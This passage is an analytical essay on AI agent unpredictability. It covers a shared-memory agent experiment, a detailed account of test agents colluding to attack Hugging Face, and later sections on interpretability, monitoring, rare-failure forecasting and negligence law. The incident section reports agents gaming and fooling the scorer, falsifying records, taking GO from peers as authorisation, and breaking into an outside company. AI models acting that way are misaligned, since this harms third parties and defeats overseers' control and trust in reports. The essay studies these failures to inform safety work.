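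*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to coordinate their actions, as when two mail agents each leave a student's question for the other to answer. In conflict, agents with different goals do damage by competing. In collusion, agents cooperate when the people in charge need them to act separately, as when two suppliers' pricing agents keep prices high. The paper also lists factors that raise the risk, including emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack.

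### Four agents and a shared scratch space

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would cooperate without knowing that other agents were present. They gave short arithmetic problems to groups of four agents. Two agents in each group had complete problems, and the other two each had half of the same problem. In one group, for example, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298, another had to add up the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither received the other's number, so neither could work out the answer ($34 \times 39 = 1326$) alone.

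Each agent could save notes in a store. Its instructions described the store as a convenience for its own work, but all four agents used the same one. The instructions never mentioned other agents, though they told each agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". In this group, all four agents looked in the store, found it empty and saved their own results. When the two agents that each had only half a problem looked again, each found an entry named after the quantity it was missing, read it and submitted 1326.

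With a shared store, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 groups. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description and got 47 of 50. When each agent had a private store, with nothing else changed, the figure was 0 of 50 in both experiments. The researchers had designed the problem so that no agent could solve it alone, so the zero mainly confirms that the agents had no other way to communicate. It is more surprising that they used the shared store so reliably when nobody had told them it was shared.

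With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, removing the ordinary instruction to check again cut the number of groups in which any agent read another's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked in the store at the start, when it was empty, but not later. Models also differed in whether they saved their half of the calculation at all. But in 493 of the 501 groups where another agent's entry became visible, at least one agent read it.

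This group-level behaviour is therefore very regular, and anyone who has seen a few of these groups can predict the next one well. Someone who understood the model perfectly but thought the stores were private would have predicted failure every time, because she lacked one fact about the surroundings that the engineer who set up the store could have told her.

The same group also had a small coordination failure. The two agents with complete problems were working on different number sequences, but both saved their result under the name "eighth_term". The second agent saved its result five seconds after the first and overwrote it, so the first agent read back 77 instead of the 52 it had written. It noticed the error and submitted 52. A less careful agent might have submitted the other agent's result.

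Each group in the experiment was tiny and had a simple task. Groups that mix different models may also behave differently. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that other researchers found leading agents coordinate well with copies of their own model but poorly with different models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much larger group of agents turned a shared piece of software into a message board. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer programs, and during the tests its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,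 an AI safety group.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, which it submits as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on separate virtual computers and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But the agents all installed software through the same copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and can fetch them from outside.

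Agents had misused Artifactory before. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note there in May asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. In late June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory, and by 4 July their heavy use had made it unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and resumed the tests on 7 July, launching tens of thousands of agents.

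On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the flawed code's output. It had noticed signs of other agents in Artifactory, so it created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

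The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR understands that OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. Instead, they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

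On 9 July a second agent with the same impossible task found the board. It had much more computing time left, so it took over the first agent's notes and began to assign work to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent. The agents specialised, set up mailboxes, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage what they shared.

Several agents also agreed to experiments that could ruin their own results but give other agents information about the scorer. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, too late for that agent to learn from it. With a message board, however, the agent could arrange for the information to reach agents that were still running. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined.

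The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research on the scorer. Some agents thought that private datasets there might contain records of earlier test runs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private files. Another agent confirmed the method and passed it on, and that afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on a server.

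Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the scale and cooperation were well beyond what one investigator had expected.

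At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July.

### How the agents influenced one another

These models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR used this text to study why agents joined. It had an AI classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 appeared to want information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group (an agent could have several reasons). Many recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

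OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its instructions covered only the program in its task. Another agent then posted GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. If OpenAI had tested that agent alone, the test might have ended with the pause, and the agent would have seemed well behaved. A complete account of the model could have shown that it would accept a message from an unfamiliar agent as permission, but only if someone had thought to check for that behaviour.

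The agents sometimes restrained each other too. One asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of a dataset to request access. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was mainly collusion, because the agents cooperated when OpenAI needed them to work separately. There was also plenty of miscoordination, with agents overwriting each other's files and ignoring requests to pause. One announced a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections.

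### Limits of the investigation

The three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They did not examine how training produced the behaviour. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their text, but METR says the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the removals METR marks.

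The records cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They include about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents doing the reading made mistakes, some of which the investigators noticed only later, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR did not catch them lying but could not rule it out.

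The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from searching the board for known text patterns. The figure of 700 attackers and the counts of motives are less certain because they depend on an AI's judgement of what each agent was doing and why.

### Conditions outside the model

The agents' surroundings contributed to the attack. Artifactory did not separate its users, so agents on different computers could see traces of each other's work. This resembles the shared store in the arithmetic experiment, except that OpenAI had not intended it. Artifactory also had previously unknown flaws that gave the agents a route to the internet.

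The second fact is that some tasks were impossible. METR reports that ExploitGym's makers estimate that between 30% and 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw, which they did not plan. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If $D$ is the number of tasks discussed, the ratio between the two groups' chances of being discussed is

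$$\frac{0.93\,D/198}{0.07\,D/700} \approx 47.$$

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Impossibility may not have been the cause, because agents also worked longest on the hardest tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board.

The agents' false belief about scoring also came partly from their surroundings. Their instructions said that they would fail if they used any other approach, and the published paper on ExploitGym described a check for this, so the belief was reasonable given what they had read. Someone who fully understood the model might have predicted that it would believe the paper, but to predict that the belief would be false, she would also have had to know that OpenAI's scorer worked differently.

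### Whether the group or the model made the event

On one reading, the group and its surroundings produced the attack. The programmer Simon Willison calls the impossible tasks the instigating factor. METR concludes that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The experiments on the scorer are the best evidence for this, because an agent that has stopped can't use what it learns. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not tell how much of their cooperation was useful and how much was distraction.

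A competing explanation is that the attack followed from the models' known tendencies to persist and to cheat on tests. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When it reviewed one training run that contributed to the model, it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common as training went on, and that some of this behaviour earned rewards. In May an agent in training had already used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone would prevent similar incidents. Their doubt fits this explanation, because a model that keeps looking for a way round its limits will eventually test any new barrier.

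Even the habit of forming a group came partly from training. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, increased during the same kind of training. It believes the models learned to cooperate in official teams and kept doing so in settings where they were supposed to work alone. A good enough account of the model might have revealed this tendency before July.

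Each reading explains part of the event. The models' tendencies explain why so many agents tried to cheat, but not why about 700 of them attacked the same company within about a day. That required one agent to find credentials and hundreds of others to read about the discovery. But a shared folder would have done little harm if the agents had stopped when their tasks proved impossible.

Nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face on 11 July, because this depended on credentials that strangers had left exposed and on which agent found them first. But someone who knew that these models cheat, persist and trust each other, and that many of them would face impossible tasks with a shared place to write, could have expected them to cheat together. The strong claim about surroundings therefore fails for kinds of harm. It does better for guaranteed limits. OpenAI thought the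 isolation guaranteed such a limit, but the isolation depended on Artifactory as well as on the separate computers, and nobody had shown that Artifactory would maintain it.

### Rerunning the agents alone or with solvable tasks

To separate the two readings, researchers could run a version in which the same agents do the same tasks but cannot communicate. Each agent would need its own copy of Artifactory with the same flaws, much as Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store. Removing Artifactory would cut off the agents' internet access too, so the result would not show which loss had mattered. Researchers would also need a simulated internet, both to protect real companies and because some of the agents in July exchanged files through outside websites.

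The number of agents would have to stay the same, since 1,200 separate attempts may succeed where one fails. If lone agents broke into outside companies about as often and as deeply as the group did, the models' tendencies would be enough to explain the attack. If they cheated but rarely got beyond their own computers, the message board must explain the difference. Researchers would have to repeat each version several times, because a single lucky find can change the course of a run.

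Another version of the experiment would leave the agents connected but give them only solvable tasks. If the board stayed nearly empty, the impossible tasks were a necessary trigger. If agents still gathered there and attacked other companies, the danger would extend to ordinary work. The solvable tasks would need to keep agents busy for as long as the impossible ones did, or the experiment couldn't separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of time. A further version would tell the agents truthfully how OpenAI scored the test. They might then submit their calculated flags on the first night, which would still be cheating but would leave them little reason to attack Hugging Face.

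Neither METR nor OpenAI reports a rerun with isolated agents or with solvable tasks. METR could not have done one with the main research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the attack. In the closest published test, a set of preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software of its commercial coding product. Compared with the simpler instructions OpenAI uses for research, this could reduce the tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. Such a large effect from a change outside the weights counts against explaining the attack by the model alone. But the test may have used a different model, and OpenAI does not say whether the agents in it could communicate, so it does not show how much the group contributed.

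## How far interpretability and testing could restore prediction

Rerunning a group of agents shows what they do in the settings somebody thought to try. Interpretability researchers hope for an explanation of the model that also covers settings nobody has tried. Such an explanation would make some predictions about agents much easier, but it would hardly help with others, because the missing information is about the surroundings.

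### Interpretability in late 2026

Much recent work is on neurons, the small units of a network that each compute a number and pass it on as a signal. Many researchers thought individual neurons were too confusing to study, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsidered this view at Anthropic by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For instance, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name John in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that although a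 model usually spreads a fact over many neurons, those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire had AI agents write short descriptions of the neurons in another open model. Given only a description, a second AI could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text is an easy comparison. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), wants the methods tested on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot, because the test of an explanation is whether it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An agent that works among strangers may encounter all three kinds of input.

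Similar doubts apply to attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that what a head does across the full range of text rarely matches what a narrow experiment suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

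Nobody has a complete account of any large language model, and producing one is no longer the main aim of two leading interpretability teams. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. The claim about surroundings is supposed to hold even with a complete account of the model, so the fairest way to test it is to assume that we have one.

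### What a complete account would add

Anyone who has a model's weights can find out how likely each action is for a given input by running the model. But there are too many inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible inputs of only ten tokens. A complete account of the model would therefore have to let a researcher answer questions about whole classes of inputs, such as which ones lead the agent to leak a file, and the highest probability of a leak for any input in the class.

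An account of how a model turns inputs into actions would help very little with predicting an agent's exact actions, which also requires knowing the actual inputs and their order. It would help most with predicting the kinds of action the agent might take. A researcher could search the account for every kind of input that leads to a dangerous action, including kinds that no tester had imagined. She would still have to know what the agent's tools do, since deleting a file is harmless if there is another copy.

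Interpretability can already help a little with predicting agents' behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that looking at neurons helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models.

The account helps statistical prediction more if the model behaves similarly across websites. Suppose it shows that an agent works around 2% to 4% of the restrictions it runs into, whatever the website. If a share $r$ of its tasks contain a restriction, the overall rate of workarounds must lie between $0.02\,r$ and $0.04\,r$. The owner then needs to estimate only $r$, not how often the agent will visit each page. If $r$ is 10%, she can expect two to four workarounds in a thousand tasks, and a new website changes that range only if it changes $r$. Anthropic's October cases suggest that models have general tendencies like this one, though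 nobody has shown that the rates vary so little between websites.

A complete account could also support something close to a guaranteed limit. Suppose that it proves that the probability of a certain request, such as one to delete a database, is never more than $\epsilon$ for any input. Then over $n$ steps

$$P(\text{at least one such request}) \le n\,\epsilon,$$

however cleverly the surroundings respond to the agent, because the bound holds for every input they could supply. If $\epsilon$ is one in a billion, the chance of such a request in a million steps is at most 0.1%. Undecidability does not rule out a proof of this kind, because a model accepts inputs only up to a certain length and so has finitely many of them. But nobody knows how to produce one for a large model.

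Restricting an agent's tools can reduce that 0.1% to zero, whatever the model's probabilities. An owner can do this without understanding the model, but understanding it would help her choose which permissions to remove. If she doesn't know how her agent might misuse a web browser, she has to block a great deal to be safe. If she knew that the only danger came from submitting forms, she could block form submission and allow everything else. The restriction also has to work, and understanding the model would not reveal flaws in software like Artifactory.

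### Simulating a deployment

A developer can also estimate failure rates by running an agent in a simulation of the place where it will work. Before opening an office shop, for example, she could let the agent serve customers for a thousand simulated months. Each run supplies a full sequence of inputs, including the consequences of the agent's own mistakes, so she doesn't have to assume errors are independent.

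The simulation has to contain a model of the world, and that model will leave things out. A designer might well include customers who haggle over chocolate milk and never think of tungsten cubes. Suppose that 99% of real tasks are just like the simulated ones, on which the agent fails once in a million, and that the other 1% are of a kind the simulation lacks. If $q$ is the failure rate on those tasks, the real rate is

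$$P(B) = 0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01\,q.$$

If she knows nothing about $q$, the real failure rate could be anywhere from about one in a million to one in a hundred. A simulation that correctly models 99% of the world may therefore be useless for forecasting rare failures.

A complete account of the model would make a large difference here. If it showed that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 attempts on any input that could plausibly arrive, then $q$ could not exceed $10^{-4}$, and the real rate could not exceed about two in a million. She would then know that the missing tasks could do little harm, even without knowing what they were. This seems to me the best argument that interpretability can compensate for ignorance of the surroundings. It works only for models that respond tolerably to nearly everything. If the account revealed a severe weakness, she would know that she had to learn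 more about the missing 1%.

Another weakness of simulations is that a model may notice it is in one, as Anthropic's newer models did in the simulated PyPI scenario. An account of the model's internal workings could show whether that belief caused the harmful actions, and so whether the measured rate of such actions would apply to real work.

### Watching a running agent

Once an agent is running, its current input is known, so a monitor can examine the input, the model's internal activity and the proposed action before the program carries the action out. This predicts the agent's behaviour only a very short time ahead. But short forecasts work even in chaotic systems if the forecaster keeps taking new readings, and they are enough if somebody can stop the agent.

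Developers now mostly monitor models by reading what they write, including their written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable, because more of the work takes place inside the network. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that read internal activity directly. Single neurons are only moderately good detectors so far. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, they usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

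Flehmig and colleagues propose a conceptual design for a two-layer monitor. One layer flags inputs that are unlike the training data, and the other shows a human operator what is happening inside the agent so that she can decide whether to switch to a safe fallback. It is sensible to watch the inputs as well as the model, but checking for unfamiliar inputs may flag a harmless redesigned order form and miss a thief's e-mail that looks ordinary.

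False alarms are another problem. Suppose one step in a million is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful steps but wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000. In a million steps, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and probably one true alarm. The operator may soon start ignoring the alarms. A complete account of the model would remove the false alarms caused by misreading the model, which might be nearly all of them.

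But even a perfect reading of the model would not reveal that it had been deceived. If the research group leader's agent sends a draft to the thief with the stolen account, its internal activity will show an honest attempt to help the collaborator. The monitor can show what the agent believes about the sender, but somebody has to check whether that belief is true.

Monitoring would probably have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody had predicted it. An operator watching the traffic through Artifactory would have had more than two days to stop the agents after the first request for help.

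### Forecasts of failures that no test has found

Developers who lack a complete account have to rely on tests, but a model tested on thousands of prompts may go on to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to extrapolate from tests to real use, even when no test produced the behaviour in question.

They do not ask whether a prompt produced a harmful answer. They ask how likely it was to do so, which they call its elicitation probability, $p$. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe in an ordinary test, but its probability is higher than that of a prompt that the model refuses 999,999 times in a million. They then convert each probability into a score,

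$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts with a higher score. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that among the highest scores

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The riskiest of $n$ prompts should have roughly the score that a share $1/n$ of prompts exceed, which is $-(\ln n + b)/a$ on the fitted line.

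Under the formula, if the riskiest prompt's probability is written as a power of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest of 100,000.

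Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and treated small samples as the test and larger ones as real use. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all conditions, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model seem safer than it is.

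The researchers also gave a model 100,000 job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek more power. Forecasts of the probability of the worst choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does elsewhere.

These are good results for failures nobody has observed, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the test prompts and the real ones coming from the same distribution, so that real use differs from the test only in size. They hope that past queries will often be a fair guide to future ones, but note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. The assumption is harder to satisfy for agents than for the single prompts in these experiments. The input at an agent's fortieth step includes 39 earlier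 actions and whatever websites and people sent back, so the test has to reproduce the surroundings as well as the opening request.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to using temperature readings near a lake's surface to predict how cold the water is at depths that are hard to measure. A hot spring at the bottom would make that prediction wrong, and a rare kind of prompt can do the same to a forecast about a language model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a case where one prompt in a hundred million belongs to a rare, dangerous kind. A test with a million prompts will probably contain none of them, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. The forecast can therefore be far too low even if the test is a fair sample of real use.

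They found such errors with real prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of conversations. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low. They argue that no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed if the model's behaviour on them carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. They therefore retrain the model until its smaller failures indicate how bad the larger ones will be. This cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a game where the model has to keep a password secret, but the improvement on the toxic prompts was much smaller. A complete account of the model would offer another solution, because a researcher could use it to find the rare kind of input before anyone sends it.

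Partial understanding of a model's internals already reduces the sampling needed to measure rare behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% produced at least one harmful reply when it answered each request 10,000 times. The researchers cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 by altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collecting answers from the altered copy, and weighting each answer by how much more or less likely the original was to give it.

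They also found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who measures one version of a request may therefore learn little about how the model answers when other people word it differently.

### Three million tasks

Suppose that an agent fails once in a million tasks and that failures are independent. If $p$ is the failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tasks is

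$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

For three million tasks, the probability of at least one failure is $1-e^{-3}$, or about 95%. The owner's statistical prediction is excellent, and she can expect about three failures, but she still cannot predict which tasks will fail.

If the real surroundings raise the failure rate tenfold, the expected number of failures rises from three to 30. The chance of at least one failure can't rise by much, because it was already 95%. But if the owner has prepared for up to seven failures, the probability that her preparations are enough falls from nearly 99% to less than one in a million. In a smaller deployment of 300,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure rises from 26% to 95%.

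The tenfold rise can happen without any change in the model. For example, all the failures might come from one kind of misleading web page, which causes a failure 1% of the time. If one test task in 10,000 includes such a page, the measured failure rate is one in a million. If one real task in 1,000 includes it, the rate rises to one in 100,000.

An owner who understood the model would know that these pages are the danger and could count them. In the first 10,000 tasks she would expect about one but see about ten, enough to show that the tests no longer apply. There is only about a 10% chance that a failure has occurred by then. An owner who counts only failures would wait 100,000 tasks, on average, for the first one, and a single failure would not tell her that the rate had changed. Combining knowledge of the model with observation of its surroundings therefore gives much earlier warning.

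Failures are often not independent, because agents that share a model tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same page. Suppose failures come in batches of 30 because a redesigned website misleads that many agents before anyone notices. At an average of one failure per million tasks, the chance of at least one failure in three million tasks falls from 95% with independent failures to about 10% with batches, but when a batch occurs the owner has to deal with 30 failures at once. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic, so a failure count may be a poor measure of the damage.

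Testers can at least measure how sensitive an agent is to its surroundings by changing them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes running the same tasks with and without tool faults, then dividing the agent's accuracy with faults by its accuracy without them. A ratio close to 1 means that the faults barely reduced accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about faults the testers did not think of.

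### Explaining a whole system

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* gives several reasons why explaining single steps does not explain the failure of a whole run. One is that the explanations have no common unit. One method might highlight the pixels that mattered in an image and another the words that mattered in a text, while a log lists the actions the agent took, so an investigator cannot easily decide whether the image or the choice of tool contributed more to the failure. Another is that errors take time to appear. A misread image might restrict the agent's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and cause a visible failure three steps later still.

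The paper also explains why SHAP, a popular method for interpreting models, does not work for agents. SHAP measures what each input contributes by comparing the model's results with and without it, in every combination with the other inputs. Most of these comparisons make no sense for the parts of an agent. An agent that cannot read its input can't plan or use tools either, so there is no meaningful way to divide the credit between reading and planning.

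*Interpreting Agentic Systems* proposes that developers equip agent platforms with tools for tracing causes across many steps and simultaneous tasks, and check these tools on artificial systems with planted faults. It recommends that researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, and test this with specialists doing realistic oversight tasks. It also recommends that regulators require companies to explain sequences of decisions and exchanges between agents, instead of auditing each part separately.

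The paper argues for these proposals but does not test them. The standard for judging explanations is the most valuable of them, because it could show that the tracing tools don't work. Researchers could stop agent runs halfway, give one group of engineers the traces and another only the ordinary logs, and ask both to predict what will happen next. They could then change the surroundings and ask again. Planted faults are a weaker test, since whoever plants them already knows what sort of thing can go wrong.

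The paper's stronger claim, that a system's failures cannot be reduced to explanations of its parts, is doubtful. Somebody who knew every part could run the agents together and watch the failure develop, as with the two agents that share a store, though a list of separate explanations would not be enough. With a thousand agents, this would be expensive, and the record might be too long for anyone to read, as METR found with its transcripts. A good tracing tool would help by identifying the few messages that mattered.

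An agent's owner can trace only the systems it has access to. A purchasing company can trace its own agent but not the supplier's, because the supplier's model, instructions and notes are private. Even if the supplier shared them, it might switch to another model a week later.

### Principle, cost and choice

Interpretability cannot remove part of this remainder, even in principle. An account of a model does not include the inputs that other people will send it, so it cannot predict the model's behaviour exactly in open surroundings. It also cannot help the agent tell a thief's message from an identical honest one. Information from outside the model might help with both problems. Long, exact forecasts of chaotic groups are also beyond interpretability in principle.

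Developers and buyers could reduce much of the remaining unpredictability by spending more money. A supplier's agent is unpredictable to the buyer because its design is secret, but a contract could require the supplier to disclose the design and give notice of changes. Larger simulations, live monitors and tracing tools also cost money. Testing becomes much more expensive as failures become rarer. An agent that fails once in a million tasks has only a 5% chance of passing three million tests without a failure. For the same confidence in a failure rate of one in a billion, a developer would need three billion tests. At a dollar each, these would cost $3 billion, so she would probably run fewer.

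Finally, the endless variety of inputs comes from a decision to let the agent work in open surroundings. Consider an ordering agent that accepts only a form with one of 200 products and five boxes to tick. There are $200 \times 2^5 = 6{,}400$ possible forms, and its owner can test every one. If she lets customers write to it in their own words, she can't test even a tiny fraction of what they may send. Most owners want agents because agents can handle free text, so they have a reason to accept the uncertainty. But there are often options between a form and the open internet, and smaller decisions also matter. For example, letting the ordering agent remember the last ten forms instead of starting afresh with each one raises the number of cases to check from 6,400 to about $10^{38}$.

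## What a person must be able to foresee to be blamed or held liable

Anyone who lets an agent deal with strangers accepts that she can't predict exactly what it will do. Her liability for any harm it does depends partly on how much the law expects her to have foreseen. Unpredictable surroundings would excuse nearly everyone if the law required her to foresee the particular sequence of events, but very few people if she only had to foresee the general kind of harm. Courts have argued about this for more than a century, mostly in cases about trains, fires and children.

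### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

In an American negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was a cause in fact and a proximate cause of the claimant's injury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause.

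The best-known dispute about duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard accidentally made a passenger drop a package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, standing some distance away. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to everyone else and that foreseeability should be considered under proximate cause. Most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether there is a duty, though a few, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have stopped. The difference matters because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it.

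For breach, the jury weighs the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable harm against the cost of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that the research group leader's mail agent leaks a confidential file once in 20,000 messages, that it handles 10,000 messages a year, and that each leak does $50,000 of damage. She can expect half a leak a year, or $25,000 of damage. If a list of approved addresses would prevent the leaks and cost her $2,000 a year in lost time, she is careless not to use one. If the only precaution were an assistant who read every message for $60,000 a year, Hand's formula would not require it.

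This calculation needs only a statistical prediction, or a rough estimate where nobody has measured the rate. The claimant does not have to show that the defendant could foresee her exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, though the driver who killed the teenagers will owe far more in damages.

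Proximate cause then limits which results the careless person has to pay for. One Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". English law has a similar test, called remoteness, under which the defendant pays only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Neither test specifies how broadly a court should define the kind of damage.

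### A paraffin lamp, a cauldron and an abandoned boat

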